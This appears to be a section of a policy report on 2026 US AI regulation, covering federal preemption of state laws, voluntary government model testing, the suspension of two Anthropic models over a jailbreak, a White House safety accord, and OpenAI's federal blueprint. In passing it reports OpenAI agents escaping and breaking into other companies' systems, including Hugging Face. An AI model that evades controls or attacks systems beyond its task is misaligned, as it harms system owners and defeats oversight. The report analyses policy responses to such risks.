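The order's complaint about states regulating beyond their borders has more substance. Developers usually train one model for the whole country, so they cannot easily follow a state's training rules only within that state. S&P Global reported that Republican Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy argued in a letter to the Commerce Department that the RAISE Act's breadth made New York a "de facto national regulator".

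The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from very tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states, which supplied almost all the pork sold there. The producers argued that one state was dictating how the whole industry farmed. The Court rejected their challenge and held that a law's practical effects in other states do not make it almost automatically invalid. An AI developer could argue that its case is different because separate versions of a model cost far more than separate supplies of pork, but it would need evidence of the cost.

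*Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959) is more useful to the government. The Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring a type of truck mudguard that conflicted with the type Arkansas required. A truck could not legally cross both states without changing its equipment. The state frontier laws do not conflict in this way. A developer that meets the incident-reporting deadline in New York and Illinois also meets California's longer one. The government would have a much stronger case if two states required opposite changes to a model's outputs.

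Congress can also authorize state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause, because the doctrine protects Congress's own power over commerce. If Congress set minimum federal standards and clearly allowed stricter state rules, challengers would have little to argue under this doctrine.

### EPIC's case and the government's reply

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group in Washington, has opposed each of the administration's moves. Four days after the order, EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wrote that the US president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The group makes its fullest argument in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

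EPIC argues that under the Constitution only Congress can make federal law, and that Congress has passed no statute preempting state AI laws. Congress rejected the freeze in 2025. EPIC concludes that the administration is trying to impose, through an order and an agency statement, a policy that Congress wouldn't pass.

It also disputes the FTC's reading of Section 5, arguing that consumers reasonably expect companies to obey the law, including state law, so a company that complies is not misleading them. EPIC adds that discrimination by an algorithm probably violates Section 5 itself. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Someone who loses an apartment because of a biased score usually had no say in which software the landlord used. The FTC applied the law this way in its case against the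 pharmacy chain Rite Aid. It found that a facial recognition system had injured consumers, especially women and Black, Asian and Latino customers, and it faulted the company for failing to test the system's accuracy.

The government in effect replies that it is enforcing existing law. Congress enacted Section 5, so the Constitution displaces any state law that really conflicts with it, without another vote in Congress. The order leaves the final decision on lawsuits to judges, and in it Trump promises to work with Congress on a national standard. The White House also called AI development "inherently interstate" in its March 2026 recommendations.

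This answers the charge that the president is legislating by decree, but it also shows how little the order can do alone. The administration can sue, and the FTC can explain how it interprets its statute, but neither can declare a state law void. EPIC's argument about consumer expectations is less conclusive, since a customer in Texas may not expect a developer to adjust a model to comply with Colorado law. But the developer could resolve that by disclosing the adjustment, so the FTC's theory would still need a state law that a company cannot obey while disclosing that it does so.

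The threat of enforcement can still affect developers before any court rules. A developer might face an FTC investigation if it adjusts its model to limit liability in Colorado, or action by Colorado's attorney general if it doesn't. EPIC calls this coercion. The uncertainty burdens the companies that the order was meant to relieve, though larger ones can more easily afford lawyers.

### The White House letter on Utah's HB 286

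The White House got quicker results from a letter to Utah's Republican legislature. HB 286, by Republican Doug Fiefia, resembled California's SB 53, with the same compute threshold and a similar revenue test. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers of chatbots with a million monthly users would also have needed a child protection plan if minors could foreseeably use the chatbot. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

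On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The one-page letter gave no legal justification, according to Roll Call. The bill then died in the Senate.

Trump had exempted child safety laws from the preemption he wanted his advisers to recommend to Congress, but the exemption does not limit lawsuits, funding conditions or letters to state legislators. The White House did not suggest keeping the child protection plan and dropping the rest.

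The letter's effect is hard to separate from other doubts about the bill, but Utah's Republican legislators had more reason to heed the White House than Democrats elsewhere did. New York and Illinois went ahead with their frontier laws. Fiefia had already said that the executive order went too far and that a national framework should come through Congress. In June he defeated a sitting Republican senator in a primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent. He will join the chamber where his bill died.

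## The White House framework and voluntary testing

Executive Order 14365 told two White House advisers to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws, and they released their recommendations on March 20, 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The administration then began seeking access to new models before their release but still opposed binding safety rules.

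### The March recommendations

The White House framework, a short list of requests to Congress, created no legal obligations. ZwillGen's *White House AI Policy Framework* (2026) calls it an "ask". According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, it covers child protection, effects on communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, workforce training and preemption.

The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens and create a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House treats as a matter of interstate commerce and national security. States also could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. They would keep their general laws on fraud,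 consumer protection and child safety, their control over where companies build data centers, and their rules on government use of AI, including in policing and education.

These limits conflict with some of the powers that states would keep. If criminals used a chatbot to write scam messages, a state might sue the developer under its consumer protection law for failing to stop them. The state would be enforcing a general law, which the White House would allow, but it would also be penalizing a developer for other people's crimes, which the White House would forbid. Colorado's new law raises a similar problem. An employer may lawfully reject an applicant without using AI, so a court would have to decide whether Colorado's requirement that a human reconsider an automated rejection is an undue burden. Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor, told AP that a federal law like this could strike down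 parts of Texas's AI law and leave the rest in effect.

The White House asked for few binding duties on developers, and most of them concerned children. It asked Congress to require parental controls, age checks that protect privacy, and safeguards against sexual exploitation and self-harm, and to consider a federal rule against unauthorized digital replicas of people. Even on child safety, it cautioned against vague standards and open-ended liability (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). Its free speech proposal would restrain federal agencies from pressuring AI companies over lawful content and would place no duty on the companies.

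The recommendations would not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, publish safety frameworks or report incidents. The White House opposed a new federal AI regulator and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. On catastrophic risk, it asked only that national security agencies have the technical capacity to evaluate advanced systems. Like the 2025 freeze, the recommendations would probably have removed state safety rules for frontier models without replacing them.

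House Republican leaders endorsed the plan at once, but a bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, saw the sections on children and electricity prices as an attempt "to build a larger tent". Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected that the plan lacked strong accountability for AI companies.

### Blackburn's draft and the June talks

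Two days before the White House released its plan, Senator Marsha Blackburn published a draft of the Trump America AI Act. Her draft would have placed far more duties on companies and displaced less state law than the White House's. According to a comparison by the law firm Steptoe, Blackburn's draft has no general override of state AI laws and leaves all generally applicable laws in place, though some parts have their own preemption clauses. Its child safety rules set a minimum, so states could still give minors greater protection.

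Blackburn's draft would also have imposed a duty of care on chatbot developers, required bias audits, given individuals new rights to sue and made companies report job losses linked to AI. According to Alston & Bird, another law firm, it would have repealed Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Blackburn also differed on copyright from the White House, which believes that training on copyrighted work is lawful but wanted to leave the question to the courts.

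By June the White House was offering to support technology bills that Congress wanted, including the Kids Online Safety Act, in return for preemption of some state AI laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026), which relayed an Axios report. Blackburn led the talks. The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to protect minors, so this preemption would at least have come with a federal rule, but that rule would not replace state requirements on frontier models.

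The negotiators had not published bill text by June 12, when New York Attorney General Letitia James subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of states. She wanted documents on advertising, health data and children, which are ordinary consumer protection subjects. She also asked about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy depends heavily on training, so a ban on state regulation of "AI development" could block that part of an investigation unless Congress drafted the exception for consumer protection carefully.

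### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic shared Mythos only with vetted companies, through a program called Project Glasswing. *White House postpones executive order on AI* (Gold and Holmes, 2026) describes the model's announcement as the point when the administration moved away from its hands-off approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross argued for giving security officials a larger role in evaluating models.

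Trump planned to sign an order on voluntary testing on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand, saying the order "could've been a blocker" to American AI. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its public release, while some companies wanted about 14. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. He had already left his post as White House AI adviser. Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, in private on June 2, with the period cut to 30 days. The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

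Much of the order concerns defense against cyberattacks. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen federal systems and the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and the government would find and repair software flaws together. Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to design the testing program.

### How the testing works

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to measure the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the agency's director decides whether it qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This early access is meant to let organizations such as banks and utilities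 repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. Public release comes after the partners get access, so a developer that takes part in every step could wait more than 30 days to release its model.

Officials cannot veto a release under this program. Trump wrote that nothing in the testing section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not meet it.

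The administration finished the detailed framework by August 3 and presented it to companies at the White House the next day, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the terms, based on sources and other reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. The government would hold them in high-security environments and might limit access even for the developer's own staff.

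That last term matters because a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's escaped agents did. But a company may have used a nearly finished model internally for months before it is tested. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though their developers would have little reason to volunteer. Smaller American labs that publish their weights fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

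The administration has also made the results harder to see. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. OpenAI was among the companies that defended the center. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in the autumn the administration refused to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

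### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could also act without a company's consent. It sent Anthropic an export control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, was already on sale to the public. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

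In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and argued that other public models could find them too. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that account. According to earlier reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department acted after Amazon and other companies warned it about jailbreaks.

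Late in June, Commerce let about 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Infostart's *Már bárki hozzáférhet a veszélyesnek ítélt mesterséges intelligenciákhoz is* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters.

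Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that wants binding federal rules, has made the broader accusation that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". It wrote this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law, but gave no examples there. The June directive is one confirmed case, since a US official told Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter, but it withdrew models that Anthropic had already released. OpenAI also limited new models to trusted partners after government requests, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of CNBC's reporting. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve or reject releases and that companies make those decisions voluntarily.

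One order and one reported set of requests are not enough evidence that the government "regularly" prevents releases, though private requests may leave no public record. The complaint about criteria is better supported, since the letter to Anthropic gave no specifics, the NSA's benchmarks are classified, and the August framework remains secret. The official's denial is inconsistent with the Anthropic case, in which the company had no choice.

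The June order does not rule out another such directive. Its ban on mandatory licensing applies only to the testing program, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. Earlier cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others before launch.

### The accord of September 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' systems and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace, Trump invited technology executives to the White House on September 29. Six signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). They were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI.

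*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, especially for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

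The audit provision goes further than the California and New York laws, which require no audit. It also changed the administration's position. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, officials had distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate models because of those groups' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favor slowing AI development. Two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators.

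The arrangement resembles the way public companies check their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee. But financial auditors follow common standards under an oversight body that the federal government supervises. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord has no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. According to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*, companies choose their own evaluators, need not publish the findings and face no penalty for breaking the agreement. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will also write the standards used to evaluate them.

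Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord. On October 4, he announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

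The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei said after the meeting that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion". Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted Congress to require testing and incident reports now. He argued that the companies themselves were warning that AI was advancing faster than its safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026).

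### The 2023 commitments

Amodei and Brockman had attended a similar White House announcement three years earlier. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to President Biden, and eight more companies joined that September. The companies agreed to let independent experts test their models, to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations, and to research bias and threats to privacy.

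| | 2023 commitments | August 2026 testing framework | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven, then eight more | No public list | Six |
| Outside check | Tests by independent experts | Government review for up to 30 days | Auditor or evaluator chosen by the company |
| Public reporting | Regular reports on capabilities and limits | Framework itself is secret | None required |
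| Penalty | None | None | None |

The 2026 accord is more specific about who inside a company must check its safety controls. It also covers models that break into other systems, which had become a real problem by then. But it leaves out bias, privacy and the public reporting that gave outsiders a better chance of noticing a broken promise.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the companies' voluntary promises "an important bridge to government action", and Biden issued his executive order on AI that October. Trump, by contrast, now presents voluntary promises as an alternative to new rules.

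Critics raised the same objection in 2023 that Warner raised in 2026. James Steyer of Common Sense Media said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge", according to Fortune (2023). *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* (2023) noted that the companies might already have been following most of the commitments. The FTC could in principle treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to keep "robust" controls.

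### Voluntary testing as a substitute for law

The case for voluntary testing rests mainly on speed. The administration finished its testing framework about four months after the announcement of Mythos, while Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 2028. Officials can also change a benchmark as models improve, without asking Congress to amend a statute. Classifying some tests also makes sense, because a published list of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers.

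The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which companies qualify, how long a review lasts, who decides and how a company can appeal. Without that information, a smaller lab cannot tell whether it should submit a model, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies equally. Critics with opposite views on regulation have objected to this secrecy. ARI objected that only technology companies knew the rules. Adam Thierer, who had proposed the freeze on state AI laws, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to run the program in public.

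A voluntary program also depends most on the companies it most needs to reach, because a developer that suspects its model would do badly can decline the test, and one whose model does badly can still release it. Companies may take part because they fear another directive like the one against Anthropic. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the program as voluntary in form but backed by significant institutional machinery. If fear of export controls secures cooperation, the program does have a penalty, but one without published standards.

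A statute could give the government the power to block releases and limit that power. Anthropic's June statement supported such a power if the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". ARI proposes letting senior officials halt a dangerous model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and ended through negotiation, whereas ARI's rule would have required the government to defend its case within days. However, Congress would have to pass such a law, and it has not yet agreed on a much simpler one.

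Voluntary testing also leaves state law in place. A company that submits every model to the NSA must still meet California's requirements for a safety framework and incident reports. The accord would not count as an equivalent federal standard in Illinois either, because it does not legally require audits. Companies that want preemption therefore still need Congress to act, and OpenAI has gone further than the administration by proposing mandatory testing in a federal law.

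## OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework

OpenAI released its plan for a federal framework in early June 2026, the same week Trump signed his order on voluntary testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to place seven duties on frontier developers, require CAISI to test the most capable models before release, and bar states from regulating the same risks. Another chapter covers resilience. Sam Altman was in Washington that week to meet congressional leaders, including House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries.

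### Reverse federalism

The plan would be the final step in reverse federalism, OpenAI's strategy of having states pass matching laws for Congress to adopt. OpenAI offers SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as models for the national law, which would displace those state laws. In May, Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* described reverse federalism as a backup strategy that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, was pursuing because Congress was deadlocked.

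In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a testing agreement with CAISI. Both were voluntary, so a developer could have satisfied state law through commitments it chose to make. By June 2026, OpenAI instead wanted Congress to make the states' requirements binding nationwide.

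There is little evidence yet of how well the three state laws work, although OpenAI describes the states as laboratories that developed and tested these ideas. In early June 2026 only SB 53 was in force, and it had been for five months. The laws resemble one another partly because legislators removed stricter provisions from earlier drafts. Their common provisions are useful to Congress as a guide to what legislators could pass.

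### The seven duties

OpenAI presents its list as a minimum. Most of the duties have a counterpart in at least one state law.

| Duty | What developers would have to do | Closest state rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation | Test for severe risks, add safeguards and justify the remaining risk | All three require a published framework for testing and managing risk |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, with redactions | All three |
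| Independent audit | Hire an outside auditor every year (large developers only) | Illinois |
| Incident reporting | Report critical safety incidents involving deployed models | All three |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | All three require the framework to cover this |
| Whistleblower protection | Not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers | California and Illinois |
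| Accountability | Face enforceable consequences for violations | All three, with fines of up to $1 million or $3 million |

The risk evaluations would cover progress toward recursive self-improvement, which the states' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. A developer would also have to explain why any remaining risk was "appropriately managed". OpenAI did not propose a level of acceptable risk, so a developer could meet this duty with an explanation that few experts accepted.

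The duty to report incidents applies to "deployed models", which leaves a gap. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. A developer in that position could argue that it had nothing to report, because the models were being tested and at least one was not deployed.

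OpenAI was vaguest about accountability. It opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms, which leaves room for partial ones, and gave no figures for fines. In April, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, it had backed a bill to limit the liability of AI developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called the plan a serious starting point but argued that fines of a million dollars would be far too small to force compliance. He also doubted that federal officials would enforce the law consistently. He said he would be satisfied if the plan also became the position of the political committees that OpenAI supports. (The company's president, Greg Brockman, is a major political donor.)

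### Which state laws would fall

Once the federal framework is "in place", OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". The federal rules would therefore be a ceiling on frontier safety regulation, but states would keep their power over areas such as youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education. This preemption would be much narrower than the 2025 freeze.

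The clause is broader than it first appears because OpenAI defined it by risk. If Congress required audits and preempted only state audit rules, a state could still, for example, require developers to be able to shut a model down. Under OpenAI's wording, the state probably could not, even if federal law had no shutdown rule. Mowshowitz would accept a ban on state rules that duplicate federal ones. But he thinks preempting the whole subject of frontier risk concedes a lot in return for modest transparency, since Congress might never return to it.

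Two weeks after the plan's release, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, marked it up line by line in a document also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan (2026) expects years of litigation over where frontier safety ends and ordinary consumer protection begins. Khan also notes that OpenAI's definition of safety omits privacy, discrimination and fraud, the subjects of most AI regulation, and that OpenAI does not explain who would regulate them. Laws like Colorado's would probably survive, since discrimination in lending is not a frontier risk, but OpenAI did not list them among the areas it would leave to the states.

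A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders would be harder to classify. It regulates suppliers, not AI developers, but it guards against people using AI to make pathogens, a risk OpenAI wants the federal government to handle. California passed such a law in September, with OpenAI's support.

### How one model would go through CAISI

If a developer finishes a model more capable than anything on the market, Trump's order lets the developer decide whether to submit it, and the NSA tests only its hacking ability. Once CAISI was ready, OpenAI's plan would require the developer to submit the model before public release. CAISI would evaluate the model's capabilities, the strength of its safeguards and the risk of the system as customers would use it. Meanwhile, the developer could share the model with outside researchers and testing partners.

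CAISI might find that users can easily bypass the model's safeguards and get help with a dangerous virus. It would then recommend changes, such as stricter screening of biology questions. The developer could adopt all, some or none of them, because OpenAI wants CAISI to have no power to "approve or block deployments". The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If it released the model unchanged and someone used it to start an outbreak, victims might be able to sue.

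CAISI might also miss Congress's deadline because it lacked staff or computers, and the developer could then release the model "without penalty". However, OpenAI wants to ban federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognized safety evaluation, so a developer that released an untested model might lose government customers until someone evaluated it.

Only a public release triggers this process, so it would not start for a model that the company used only internally. OpenAI proposes to cover internal use through periodic technical assessments by CAISI-certified organizations. These organizations would examine progress toward self-improvement, internal deployments, the security of the weights and the company's monitoring of its own models, and report to CAISI.

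OpenAI would deny CAISI a veto mainly because it thinks no single official body should be a gatekeeper. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser whom Mowshowitz quotes, liked the choice of a civilian agency because he thought classified testing could more easily turn into a licensing system. Mowshowitz expects that security officials would step in if a test result were alarming enough, whether or not Congress had authorized them to. The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 supports that prediction. Other officials could therefore stop a developer's model even if CAISI could not, and they would not be bound by CAISI's deadlines.

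### The Institute for Security and Technology's objections

Khan's main concern is that preemption could take effect before the federal system works. A statute can end state rules the day it takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop tests, find ways to measure self-improvement and certify assessors.

OpenAI's plan has phases. Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it, have its director report to a cabinet-level official, speed up its hiring and give it access to classified computing. Mandatory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. But the phases apply to CAISI's duties, not to preemption, and a framework could be "in place" when Congress enacts it or only when it works. OpenAI set no date or test for deciding that CAISI is ready, so evaluations could be delayed indefinitely while states were already barred from acting.

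The gap would be smaller for some duties. Khan accepts that Congress could copy SB 53's definitions and penalties, and considers disclosure the easiest requirement to start because companies already publish the necessary documents. Those duties could apply from the first day. No state law requires a government evaluation before release, so preemption would not remove an existing requirement while CAISI prepared, but it would prevent states from creating one. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until CAISI had completed its first mandatory evaluations.

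Khan's second objection is that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation and whistleblowers depend on that term. An employee fired for reporting a danger might have to persuade a court that the danger was severe. Khan points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents the law covers.

Congress could borrow the states' definition of catastrophic risk, but researchers have no accepted method for measuring loss of control or self-improvement. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop one with the companies, which would also supply measurements. According to Khan, whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the labs' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

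The third objection concerns CAISI's capacity. Khan argues that if an evaluation cannot stop a release, it amounts to a government red team (a group that attacks a system to find its flaws) attached to a disclosure rule. The deadline weakens the evaluation further, because companies would release untested models when CAISI was busiest. Khan estimates that an early House draft would give CAISI about $100 million a year. That might cover the computing, but CAISI would be competing for a small number of experts whom AI companies can pay more.

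Khan thinks disclosure backed by liability would work for most risks, but not for catastrophes, since a lawsuit cannot undo one. Khan suggests that if CAISI misses a deadline, it should get a limited extension, instead of the product being permitted automatically. This seems better because it would still stop a slow agency from holding up a product indefinitely, which is OpenAI's worry, and developers would gain less from CAISI being overstretched.

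Independent audits have a similar problem, because few organizations are qualified to do them. Private assessors make sense when the government has too many products to check, as with cloud software, but there are only about five frontier labs. Khan thinks government assessors could start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. In the same month, however, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Outside assessors would be a useful safeguard if the administration can silence government ones so easily. OpenAI's requirement that developers publish CAISI's findings would also help if they published them in full.

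### The July post and Altman's forum

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15, nine days after Illinois's bill became law, Lehane (2026) urged other states to pass laws that "mirror one another". He named three essential elements: incident reports, independent audits, and published safety frameworks with risk assessments. He warned against "policy creep" and wrote that states should not take on major national security risks or technical reviews that federal experts could do better. States that followed this advice would match Illinois and go no further, which would give companies much of the benefit of a federal ceiling without an act of Congress.

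Lehane also promoted Altman's proposal for "a US-led international forum" that would set standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman had published the proposal in the *Financial Times* after a G7 meeting where the heads of the leading labs discussed international rules.

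The forum would use access to American AI as an incentive, much as OpenAI's 2025 plan used relief from state laws. Governments would have less reason to join if they could get comparable AI elsewhere, such as open-weight models from China. They might also doubt that a forum led by the United States could be impartial, since most of the companies it would assess are based there. Lehane wrote that federal legislation would give the international effort a strong foundation. Without such legislation, the United States would be asking other countries to follow standards that it had not made binding on its own companies.

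### What changed by September

Five weeks after warning states against extra provisions, OpenAI asked California lawmakers to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Under its proposal, a developer would have to promptly notify an organization in writing if a model got past the organization's security controls without permission and then accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or data. The rule would apply during development and testing, so it would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face and close the gap in the June plan.

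On September 9, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this as a call for new regulation, but most of the requirements were already in the June blueprint. The September proposal differed from the blueprint in four other areas.

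In June OpenAI had stressed the need to build CAISI gradually, but Lehane now wanted Congress to pass a law soon, even an imperfect one. He also wanted a duty to monitor models for misaligned behavior, which was not among the seven duties in June.

OpenAI had previously said that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI development, without saying when they should slow it. Lehane now wanted shared standards for when to slow or stop, and wrote that if the labs could not meet safety standards without slowing down, safety should come first. He did not propose specific standards or say who would enforce them.

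The fourth change concerned the states. Lehane still wanted their laws to converge, but he added that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". Although he did not mention preemption, he referred readers to the June blueprint as OpenAI's path to a federal law, so the company had not dropped its request for it.

Lehane attributed the shift to AI's progress, citing Astra's abilities, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution". He said the company had reconsidered some bills it had not previously endorsed because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He did not list the Hugging Face breach as a reason, though the notice rule was clearly aimed at incidents of that kind.

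OpenAI may also have commercial reasons to support a national rule, which would bind its rivals as well. Stanciuc observed that companies asking for regulation usually want a particular kind, and OpenAI could be worried about safety and still prefer rules that suit it. Its support for rules that would cost it money is better evidence of its motives than its general statements, and the California bills it endorsed vary a lot in how much they would cost it.

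### The four California bills

Lehane endorsed four bills that the legislature had already passed. Governor Newsom signed all of them within three weeks.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who must comply | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | The state must begin designating independent organizations to assess AI risks by January 1, 2028 | A state agency and the organizations it designates | September 9 |
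| AB 1405 | Auditors must register with the state and follow independence rules from January 1, 2029 | AI auditors | September 9 |
| SB 1119 | Companion chatbots need safeguards for children, annual risk assessments and independent audits | Chatbot operators | September 10 |
| AB 1864 | Sellers must follow federal standards for screening synthetic DNA orders | DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines | September 30 |

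Assessment of AI models under SB 813 is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. An early version would have given developers some protection in lawsuits by having courts presume that a company took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that lawmakers removed this provision. Certification will therefore give developers no automatic advantage in court, so they have less reason to seek it.

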